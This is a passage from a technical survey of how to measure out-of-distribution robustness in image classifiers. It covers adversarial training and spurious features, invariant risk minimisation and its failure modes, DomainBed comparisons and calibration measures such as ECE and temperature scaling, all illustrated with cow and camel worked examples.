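| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| CVaR | 89.9 | 41.8 | 0.0 | 87.8 | 78.9 |
| AT-PR | 86.4 | 48.2 | 47.4 | 98.1 | 84.7 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 50.9 | 49.2 | 97.9 | 82.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves average-case robustness "for free", and suggest that separate methods for it may have limited practical value. Adversarial training does improve PR, beating training with noise by seven points. But the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images is ten points lower, and PR does not count these errors. Over all test images, training with noise is ahead, 85.6% to 82.1%. With a budget of only 0.03, even the ordinary network beats the adversarially trained one on this measure,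 92.6% to 83.5%. At 0.12, adversarial training is well ahead of training with noise, 79.5% to 66.4%. PR alone is therefore not enough for an engineer to choose between these networks when the expected noise is mild.

### Adversarial training and spurious features

Neither version of the measure tests what happens when backgrounds change. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can make this problem worse. They begin with linear regression, in which some "core" features determine the outcome and other, spurious features are merely correlated with them. Let θ be the model's weights and s the standard deviation of its prediction error. The expected squared error under an ℓp attack with budget ε is then

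adversarial loss = (1 − c²) · s² + (c · s + ε‖θ‖_q)², with c = √(2/π) and 1/p + 1/q = 1

With no attack, this equals s², and the best model uses only the core features. An attack adds a penalty on the weights, measured in the ℓq norm dual to the attack's ℓp norm. The penalty depends on the length of the weight vector for an ℓ2 attack, the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attack, and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attack.

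Suppose a core feature and a spurious one usually have nearly the same value, so a model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each without changing its predictions much. Splitting the weight reduces the weight vector's length from 1 to 0.71 and the largest weight from 1 to 0.5, but the weights still sum to 1. Training against ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks therefore encourages the model to also use the spurious feature, because the attacker then has to spread the budget over both. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all features at once without using more of the budget, so splitting the weight doesn't help.

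Feature scale changes the result for ℓ∞. If the spurious feature is three times as large as the core feature, a weight of one third on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the core feature, but a third of the penalty. The same applies to the cow and camel example, where background is ten times as large as shape. Suppose shape agreed with the label 95% of the time. Ordinary training would then select S, which would be 95% accurate to B's 92% and would still work in the swapped future. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 would instead select B, which fails in that future, because S would have a robust accuracy of 0%.

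Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same size. The 20 networks covered two ResNet sizes, two attack types (ℓ2 and ℓ∞) and five attack budgets. On ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto new backgrounds, they measured how much accuracy falls when the background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class. Accuracy fell more than in the ordinary network for nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks. For a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

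They found the same on Waterbirds, where they retrained only the last layer on images in which 95% of the birds had the usual background. The accuracy gap between birds on usual and unusual backgrounds was larger than with ordinary training in all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks. The gap mostly grew with the budget, and the difference between the norms agrees with the theory. The theory doesn't explain why some wider networks with ℓ∞ training relied on backgrounds less than the ordinarily trained network.

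Their evidence from ObjectNet is weaker. Adversarially trained networks had a lower ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy, while the ratio for ImageNet-C stayed about constant, and they attribute the difference to broken correlations. But adversarial training also makes networks much less accurate on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 reached 56.1%, against 75.8% for the ordinary one. Less accurate networks tend to have lower ratios anyway, as on Baek and colleagues' curve for ImageNetV2. Pasting in backgrounds tests the dependence more directly, although the loss of accuracy may affect those gaps too.

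A further experiment, by Moayeri and colleagues, is more troubling for the measure itself, because it shows that high robust accuracy on ID data can come from relying on a spurious feature. They tinted CIFAR-10 images reddish in five classes and greenish in the other five, with a varying share of exceptions, and trained networks in the ordinary way. The more reliable the tint was, the more accurate the networks were under attack on test images with the same tints. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain in clean accuracy.

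### Transfer to new tasks

Adversarially trained networks do well when reused for other tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, reused ImageNet networks for 12 other classification tasks. When they kept the network fixed and trained only a new final layer, adversarially trained networks reached 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 81.3% for ordinary ones, and 81.2% against 60.1% on CIFAR-100. The difference was negligible on some datasets, such as flowers (92.1% against 91.8%). When they retrained the whole network, the advantage on CIFAR-10 shrank to one point, and across the 12 tasks adversarially trained networks did about as well as ordinary ones or better.

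These figures use the best budget for each dataset, which was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the others. Salman and colleagues suspect that fine detail is the reason. CIFAR images are tiny, so after enlargement each original pixel covers many new ones and the classes differ by large amounts. When they first shrank all 12 datasets to the CIFAR size, different budgets gave much more similar results.

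Among networks with the same budget, ID accuracy still predicted accuracy after retraining. Across six architectures trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, ImageNet accuracy accounted for 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy after retraining, compared with 79% for ordinary networks. An engineer who compares networks with different budgets by ImageNet accuracy alone would miss the benefit of adversarial training.

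The transfer results are consistent with the results on backgrounds because the two tests measure different things. In transfer, the network is retrained on labelled examples of a new task with its own classes, so good results show that its internal features are useful once those labels are available. OOD robustness concerns how a network performs without such labels. A network can therefore be an excellent starting point for retraining and still depend too much on backgrounds before it is retrained.

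### Robust accuracy on shifted data

A user who fears attackers may also face a distribution shift, and then needs robust accuracy on the shifted data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *OODRobustBench* for 706 models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 23 data shifts and six kinds of attack that the models had not been trained against. Robustness fell considerably under shift, but robust accuracy on ID data predicted robust accuracy on OOD data almost perfectly, with a linear relationship like those Miller and colleagues found for ordinary accuracy.

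Li and colleagues predict from these lines that existing training methods are unlikely to reach high robust accuracy on OOD data, even if developers keep improving it on ID data. They found that extra data, data augmentation, better architectures and certain kinds of regularisation can help. The lines justify using ID robust accuracy to choose a model that will face attacks on shifted data, but not one that will face shifted data without an attacker, because both axes measure accuracy under attack.

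## Invariance: whether the same relation holds in every environment

Invariance measures use the differences between environments, such as hospitals, to test whether the same relation holds in each. Researchers who use these measures assume that a relation that has held in every environment so far will also hold in new ones. Engineers who measure accuracy on familiar, corrupted or attacked images usually pool the data from different environments and ignore the differences between them.

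Let Φ(x) be the model's representation of an input x, meaning what the model has computed from x before its final step. It may be a long list of features or a single number. The representation is invariant if the label Y and the environment E are independent given Φ(X), so that

P(Y = y | Φ(X) = h, E = e) is the same in every environment e where the value h occurs.

Once we know Φ(x), learning which hospital x came from tells us nothing more about its label. If a model's stated probabilities are correct in every environment, those probabilities are themselves a representation that meets this condition.

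Suppose each collection of cow and camel photographs is half cows, and errors are equally common in both classes. A photograph with a green background then shows a cow 99% of the time in collection 1 and 85% in collection 2, a difference of 14 points. A photograph with a cow-like shape shows a cow 85% of the time in both. S therefore scores better on invariance and is the better classifier in the swapped future, while B scores better on corruption and on accuracy on familiar data.

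A representation can also be invariant but useless. If Φ gives every photograph the same value, the probability of a cow given that value is 50% in both collections. Interpreting an invariance score therefore also requires knowing the accuracy.

### What invariance does not mean

A model can satisfy invariance and still be more accurate in one environment than in another. Suppose its representation separates clear photographs from unclear ones, and in every environment it gets 95% of the clear ones and 55% of the unclear ones right. If 75% of the photographs are clear in one country and 25% in another, its accuracy is 85% in the first and 65% in the second, although the relation between representation and label is the same. A model can also be equally accurate in two environments without satisfying invariance. It might be right in 95% of its "cow" answers and 75% of its "camel" answers in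 one environment, and in 75% and 95% in the other. If it gives both answers equally often, its accuracy is 85% in both environments, although the reliability of a "cow" answer differs between them.

Training loss can be a poor guide when choosing between invariant models. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) constructed a family of environments with two invariant predictors. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ describes the environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, the second predictor has the lower training loss, but its loss approaches 0.50 in environments where θ is near 1/3.

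Invariance also differs from equal prediction rates, which fairness researchers call demographic parity. *On Disentangled and Locally Fair Representations* (2022) defines demographic parity as each outcome occurring at the same rate in both groups. A hospital with more sick patients should get more positive results, so enforcing equal rates can make a good classifier worse. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example where half of the labels are positive in one environment and 90% are positive in another. A classifier that is perfect in the first environment and must keep the same prediction rates in the second can be at most 60% accurate there. (They put the limit at 20%, which seems to be a slip.) Methods that make the distribution of Φ(X) equal across environments have this problem because equal feature distributions lead to equal prediction distributions.

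Engineers also call a network invariant if its output stays the same when someone shifts or mirrors the image. They build in this invariance through the network's architecture or data augmentation, because they already know which changes should not matter. Arjovsky and colleagues want to discover unknown invariances from data. B's output doesn't change if someone mirrors a photograph, or even replaces the cow in it with a camel, but the relation between that output and the label still differs between the collections.

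### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the definition into a training method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). They split the model into a representation Φ and a classifier w that turns the representation into a prediction. Let Rᵉ(w∘Φ) be the average loss of the whole model in environment e. The objective has two levels:

choose Φ and w to minimise the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over the training environments,

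subject to the condition that, in each of those environments, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss.

The loss has to depend on the size of the prediction as well as on which class it favours. If it only counted mistakes, "green means cow" would be the best rule for backgrounds in both collections, and B would satisfy the condition. With squared error or cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs the expected label, which for a green background is a 99% probability of a cow in collection 1 and 85% in collection 2. No single classifier is best in both, so the representation has to drop the background.

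This problem is hard to solve because every candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, IRMv1, in which Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is a single number fixed at 1:

minimise, over Φ, the sum over e of Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (the derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

The derivative shows whether multiplying all predictions by slightly more or slightly less than 1 would lower the loss in environment e. If it would, the predictions are too cautious or too extreme there. The weight of this penalty is λ. When λ = 0, the method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training that minimises average loss on the pooled data.

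To calculate the penalty for the cows and camels, we code a cow as +1 and a camel as −1 and use half the squared error as the loss. On the pooled data, the best predictor that uses only the background outputs +0.84 for green and −0.84 for desert. The best outputs would be ±0.98 in collection 1 and ±0.70 in collection 2. The derivative is therefore 0.84 × (0.84 − 0.98), or about −0.12, in collection 1 and +0.12 in collection 2. A predictor that uses only shape outputs ±0.70, which is best in both collections, so its penalty is zero. The losses summed over the collections are 0.29 for background and 0.51 for shape. With the penalty weighted by λ and added to the loss, the background predictor has the lower total when λ is small, and the shape predictor has the lower total once λ is above about 8.

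### Colored MNIST

To test IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues made a dataset called Colored MNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits:

1. Label the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as class 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%, so that the digit agrees with the final label 75% of the time.
3. Colour each image red or green according to its final label, but use the wrong colour for 20% of the images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

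Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments, but it predicts very badly in the test environment, much like background in the swapped future. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs for the trained networks.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
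| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |

IRM loses 17 points of accuracy in the training environments and gains 50 in the test environment, where it remains six points behind a network that receives no colour information.

The comparison was not quite fair, however. Kamath and colleagues point out that the IRM settings, including λ, were the ones that did best when selection included the test environment, while the ERM settings were arbitrary. They trained each method 100 times with random settings and a squared loss. IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, but choosing an IRM network by its results in the training environments would have led to one with a higher test loss than a model that outputs zero for every image.

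### The causal argument

Two environments alone cannot show that a relation will hold in a third. Arjovsky and colleagues fill this gap with an assumption about causes. In their example, X₁ is a cause of an outcome Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus noise with a variance of 1. The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. There are three ways to predict Y by linear regression:

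| Features used | Weights, environment 1 | Weights, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same weight in both environments. It is also the only one that still works if someone sets X₂ to a million, since that intervention doesn't affect Y.

In the general version, a new environment may change how any variable except Y arises from its direct causes, so the expected value of Y given its direct causes is the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all such environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y, and that these predictors also have the lowest worst-case risk. Finding the invariant predictor would therefore solve the OOD problem for these environments.

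The argument requires the mechanism behind Y to be stable, so it does not cover the blur future. In many image datasets, this mechanism may be so stable that IRM is hardly needed. People label these images by looking at them, so the pixels are a cause of the label, and the same picture gets much the same label everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues expect ERM to do well on such datasets. They think invariance is more useful when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy that determines the label of an X-ray image.

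The training environments also have to differ in a useful way. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so every relation looks invariant across them. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but it can also destroy the stable relation.

Finally, there have to be enough environments. For linear models with d observed variables and a representation of rank r (roughly, one that keeps r independent features), Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem requires more than d − r + d/r environments. With 20 variables and a rank of 10, the theorem requires more than 12. They have no such theorem for non-linear models, although two environments sufficed for Colored MNIST.

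### When there are too few environments

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments a linear model needs. In their setting, the label shifts the average of every feature. The size and direction of this shift are the same in every environment for some features, but vary between environments for the other d_e features, which are called environmental. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective.

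IRM finds the right predictor if there are more than d_e training environments. If there are d_e or fewer, and they are not redundant, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower training loss than the right one, so IRM selects the wrong predictor.

Suppose, for example, that two environmental features, grass and sky, each have a variance of 1. For photographs of cows, their averages are (2, 1) in the first environment and (1, 2) in the second. For camels, the averages have the opposite signs. Each feature's average changes between environments, but their sum averages 3 for cows in both, so the sum appears invariant. In a new environment where the averages for cows are (−2, −1), the sum averages −3, which wrongly indicates camels. A third training environment with averages of (3, 1) for cows would have revealed the problem, because no weighted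 sum of grass and sky has the same nonzero average in all three.

Photographs have far more than two environmental features, and datasets rarely have more than a few environments. The linear result is therefore a serious objection, even though real features are unlikely to follow the model's bell curves exactly.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses environmental features everywhere except on inputs close to the training data. It matches the right predictor on nearly all training inputs, so its penalty is tiny. For one choice of constants and 100 environmental features, the two predictors differ on at most e^(−12.5) of the training data, about four inputs in a million. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, its predictions are almost exactly those of ERM. If the environmental correlations also reverse strongly enough, it gets nearly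 every input wrong.

This proves that the penalty cannot rule out such a predictor. The proof leaves open whether training would find one, and a network would have to learn a rather odd rule to behave this way. The proof also covers several successors to IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments.

### What the practical penalty lets through

Kamath and colleagues found a failure of IRMv1 that is not caused by having too few environments. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, the digit class and the colour. With the original agreement rates, IRMv1 finds the right predictor as λ becomes very large. They then changed the rates so that the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time, while the colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In the test environment, the colour agrees only 10% of the time. The table gives losses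 as half the squared error.

| Predictor | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| True IRM (two-level objective) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version, IRMv1, depends on colour even more than ERM does. It outputs 0.96 when digit and colour both point to the positive class, and 0.29 when only the digit does. The correct values are 0.95 and 0.38 in the first training environment, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second, so the higher output is too high in both environments and the lower one is too low. IRMv1 doesn't penalise this because it only checks whether multiplying all outputs by the same number would lower the loss, and the two errors cancel. Adding environments makes no difference if colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each.

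Kamath and colleagues' equations imply that this kind of false solution appears only if the digit agrees with the label more than about 85.4% of the time, at least among predictors that treat the two classes symmetrically. The digit and label agree 75% of the time in the original dataset, so that dataset could not have revealed the false solution.

All three trained predictors in the table give the same yes-or-no answers, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. The effect was also weaker in actual networks. On a version of Colored MNIST with the new numbers, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

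Limited data cause a further problem, because even a truly invariant relation will differ slightly in measured strength between finite samples. To imitate this, Kamath and colleagues changed the agreement rates by half a point or less, and IRMv1 with very large λ then returned the predictor that always outputs zero. A similar collapse seems to appear in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), where one of two ways of optimising IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 in training and testing on both versions of Colored MNIST. That is the logistic loss of a model that gives each class a probability of 50% for every image. So λ must be large enough to remove the spurious feature but small enough to keep the useful one, and there is no principled way to choose it from the training data.

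### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and similar methods under equal conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, initially contained seven image datasets and nine training methods. Besides ERM and IRM, four methods match feature distributions across environments, one gives more weight to environments with larger errors, one trains the model on blends of images from different environments, and one trains the model to generalise from some training environments to others.

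For each dataset, they held out one environment for testing, trained on the rest, and repeated this for every environment. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, because a method can score best through a lucky choice of settings. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

Carefully tuned ERM did better on average than the best earlier published results on four datasets. The table shows percentage accuracy on held-out environments.

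| Dataset | What differs between environments | Best earlier result | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| PACS | Style, such as photograph or sketch | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Office-Home | Style | 65.5 | 67.5 |

These gains don't show that ERM is a better training method, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks with data augmentation, while most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18. The comparison of all nine methods with the same networks and the same search is fairer, and ERM was among the best there too. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) summarises the result as showing that neither IRM nor other invariance methods consistently beat ERM.

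The result depends on how researchers choose among the 20 networks for each method. DomainBed includes three selection rules, and they can be applied to B and S with the swapped future as the test environment:

| Selection rule | Assumption | B | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-back images from the training environments | The future resembles the training data | 92% | 85% | B |
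| Average accuracy on each training environment when it is left out of training | The future is one more environment of the same general kind | 92% | 85% | B |
| Accuracy on held-back images from the test environment | Labelled test data are available | 10% | 85% | S |

Suppose IRM returns B for small λ and S for large λ. Under the first two rules, the selected λ is small, so IRM is almost the same as ERM and the benchmark shows no advantage. The advantage appears under the third rule, but that rule needs labels that nobody has before the shift. DomainBed limits it to one query per choice of settings, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, because each such rule depends on its own assumption about the future.

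According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably carries no information about the correct label. Methods that remove spurious features can gain little from such data. DomainBed is therefore strong evidence against using IRM as a general replacement for ERM, but weaker evidence about how IRM performs when a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses.

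In their 2024 survey of OOD evaluation, Yu and colleagues write that no method for OOD generalisation has yet brought a large improvement across all settings. They also warn that pretraining can leak information about the test data. A pretrained network may already have seen images like those in the held-out environment, which makes newer comparisons harder to interpret.

### Scoring invariance with only one dataset

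Many datasets do not record which environment an image came from. Creager and colleagues developed a way to infer two groups that can serve as environments:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and keep it fixed.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to group 1, with the remainder going to group 2.
3. Adjust these probabilities until the IRMv1 penalty of the fixed classifier is as large as possible.

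If the fixed classifier relies entirely on a spurious feature, the split that violates invariance most separates examples where that feature agrees with the label from those where it does not. For B, group 1 would contain cows on grass and camels in deserts, and group 2 the exceptions. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues obtained roughly this split, and training with the inferred groups raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 18% compared with ERM. On Colored MNIST, the inferred groups worked better than the original environments, which differ by only ten points in how often colour agrees with the label.

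The procedure cannot identify which feature is spurious. If shape had predicted the label better than background did in the training data, the fixed classifier would have been S. The inferred groups would then be photographs where shape gives the right label and photographs where it gives the wrong one, and an invariance method trained on them would learn to ignore shape.

To turn the groups into a score for a model, researchers can measure demographic disparity, which is how far the model's answers depart from demographic parity. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) uses such a score, and *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the formula:

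disparity of f = the average, over groups g, of TV(P(f(X)), P(f(X) | g))

TV stands for total variation, a distance between two distributions. With two classes, it is the difference between the two groups in how often the model gives one of the answers. A disparity of zero means that the model gives each answer as often in one group as in the other.

The formula suits its original use, where the researchers knew every property of each image, such as its colour or position, and could change one property while leaving the others alone. The property to be predicted then has the same distribution in every group, so a perfect classifier has a disparity of zero. In inferred groups, that distribution can differ. Suppose camels turn up in meadows more often than cows turn up in deserts, so that 70% of group 1 (usual backgrounds) and 30% of group 2 (unusual backgrounds) are cows. Shape still predicts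 the class correctly 85% of the time for each class in each group. The definition of invariance concerns the probability that a "cow" answer is correct, and the last column shows how much this probability differs between the groups.

| Classifier | "Cow" answers, group 1 | "Cow" answers, group 2 | Disparity | Difference in reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 70% | 30% | 0.20 | 0 points |
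| S (shape) | 64% | 36% | 0.14 | 22 points |
| B | 70% | 70% | 0 | 100 points |

The perfect classifier has the worst disparity because one group has more cows and it labels every image correctly. S has a lower disparity only because its mistakes make that difference look smaller. B has a disparity of zero, although it gets everything right in group 1 and everything wrong in group 2. Ranking the classifiers by disparity therefore reverses the order in the last column.

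If each group were half cows, all three classifiers would have a disparity of zero, so the score would not distinguish between them. Creager and colleagues also describe a simpler way to infer groups, by putting all positive examples in one group and all negative examples in the other. A perfect classifier then has a disparity of 0.5, the highest possible value for two groups. *On Disentangled and Locally Fair Representations* likewise notes that demographic parity is of limited use when the true rates differ between groups.

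Creager and colleagues point out that group sufficiency, a criterion from fairness research, is closer to invariance. It requires the label to have the same distribution in every group, given the model's representation. Checking it requires labelled examples from each group, which are already available because the procedure that infers the groups also uses the labels.

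## Calibration: whether stated confidence stays correct

Most classifiers output a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the answer, and that probability is the classifier's confidence in it. People need the confidence when they have to decide whether to act on an answer. A self-driving car, for example, should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network is unsure whether the road is clear. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

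P(the answer is correct | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1.

The probability refers to one distribution. If a classifier stayed calibrated after a shift, its average confidence on the new images would equal its accuracy on them, and an engineer could detect a drop in accuracy without labels.

### Expected calibration error

A finite test set rarely contains many answers with exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

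ECE = the sum, over bins m, of (nₘ / n) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total.

Suppose a classifier gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 48 are correct, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.6, of which 26 are correct. Its accuracy is 0.80 in the first group and 0.65 in the second, so

ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.08.

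The classifier is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and ECE does not distinguish between the two errors. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error for high-risk uses. It is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here.

ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If all 100 answers go into one bin, average confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.74. ECE then falls to 0.04 because the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel. If the confidences differed very slightly and each answer had its own bin, a correct answer at 0.9 would have a gap of 0.1 and a wrong one a gap of 0.9, and ECE would rise to 0.34.

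Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has a positive ECE when bins are small. In a bin of 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about three points on average. An ECE of 0.03 on a thousand images in ten bins may therefore be mostly noise. ECE values are comparable only if researchers used the same bins and similar numbers of images. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that putting the same number of answers in each bin at least makes the estimation error about equal across bins.

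### Calibrated but uninformative

A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies from training is perfectly calibrated on data with the same frequencies, but its output doesn't help tell one input from another. It loses its calibration when the frequencies change. If half the animals in training were cows, it answers "cow" with 50% confidence for every animal, but in a region where only 5% of animals are cows, that answer is right 5% of the time.

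Researchers therefore often also report the negative log-likelihood, or log loss, which is the average of −log(the probability given to the true class). Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as the constant program shows. But log loss depends on accuracy as well as calibration. The table shows this for S, which uses the animal's shape, and B, which uses the background, on the pooled cow and camel photographs.

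| Classifier | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| S | 85% | 85% | 0 | 0.42 |
| B, overconfident | 92% | 99% | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| B, calibrated | 92% | 92% | 0 | 0.28 |

The overconfident version of B has a better log loss than S, although S is perfectly calibrated. Of the overconfident version's loss of 0.38, 0.28 comes from the uncertainty that remains when we know only the background, and 0.10 comes from overconfidence. An engineer can't separate the two from the total alone. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the true label, also combines them, but researchers can split it into a calibration term and terms for how informative the predictions are.

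*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) describes how post-processing can improve calibration while making confidence less useful. Suppose 70% of a network's "malignant" answers and 80% of its "benign" answers are correct on validation data. An engineer can assign 70% confidence to every future "malignant" answer and 80% to every "benign" one. This gives a good calibration score, but a doctor can no longer use the confidence to tell clear cases from doubtful ones.

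They call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones refinement, and measure it by the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. They write that common calibration methods often reduce refinement, but their results support this only modestly. Of seven calibration methods, two had lower refinement than ordinary training on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and two did on a version in which some classes are rare.

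### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that larger networks were more accurate but less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a small early network, had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a ResNet with 110 layers was more accurate but far too confident. Calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers and batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training), and better with a stronger penalty on large weights, though the researchers don't claim that these factors caused the changes.

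Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the network learned to classify more accurately at the expense of its probability estimates, with test error falling from 29% to 27% while log loss on test images rose.

Their remedy is temperature scaling. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a score z for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number T:

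probability of class k = exp(zₖ/T) / the sum, over all classes j, of exp(zⱼ/T)

With two classes whose scores differ by 3, the confidence is 95% at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on validation images. Changing T does not change the predicted class, because the same class still has the highest score. The table shows ECE in per cent before and after temperature scaling, and after matrix scaling, which fits a separate weight for every pair of classes.

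| Dataset | Network | Before | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 13.2 |
| Bird species | ResNet-50 | 9.2 | 1.9 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.5 | 1.9 | – |
| News articles | Averaging network | 8.0 | 4.1 | 9.1 |

A method with one parameter does better than one with thousands because the validation sets are small. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling had to fit 10,100 parameters on 5,000 images, and it overfit. On ImageNet, it did not converge.

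*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still recommends temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction after training, but it can fail even on in-distribution data. For networks of equal accuracy on CIFAR-100, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues report an ECE of 8.0% with temperature scaling and 6.0% without it. The trend towards overconfidence may have weakened, since *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports better calibration in newer architectures.

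The success of temperature scaling is a problem for using ID calibration as a proxy for OOD accuracy. It cut the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any predicted class, so the network's accuracy on any shifted dataset also stayed the same. A difference in ECE between two networks may therefore only mean that one of them lacks this correction, which takes a fraction of a second to compute.

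### What happens to confidence under shift

Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test images come from the same distribution. The cow and camel classifiers show what can happen when this assumption fails. In the swapped future, backgrounds mostly point to the wrong animal, and in the blur future, the animals' shapes are hard to make out. The table gives each classifier's ECE after calibration on the pooled data.

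| Photographs | B (confidence 0.92) | S (confidence 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0 | 0 |
| Collection 1 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Collection 2 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Swapped future | 0.82 | 0 |
| Blur future | 0 | 0.25 |

A temperature of about 4.3 would correct S's calibration in the blur future by lowering its confidence from 85% to 60%, but finding that temperature requires labelled photographs from that future. No temperature can correct B's calibration in the swapped future, because B is right only 10% of the time and, with two classes, confidence in the chosen answer cannot fall below 50%.

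Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of corruption at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then compared the calibration of an ordinary network, temperature scaling, ensembles and several methods that make the network's weights or signals random. An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities.

Accuracy and calibration both worsened for every method as the corruption grew stronger. Temperature scaling had a low ECE under mild corruption but a considerably higher one under strong corruption, though it was still better than no correction on these images. Ensembles had the highest accuracy and, under stronger corruption, the lowest ECE. Most of the gain came from the first five networks. The researchers also trained single networks with twice as many filters, to check whether ensembles are better simply because they are larger.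 These networks did no better than the original ones under medium or strong corruption.

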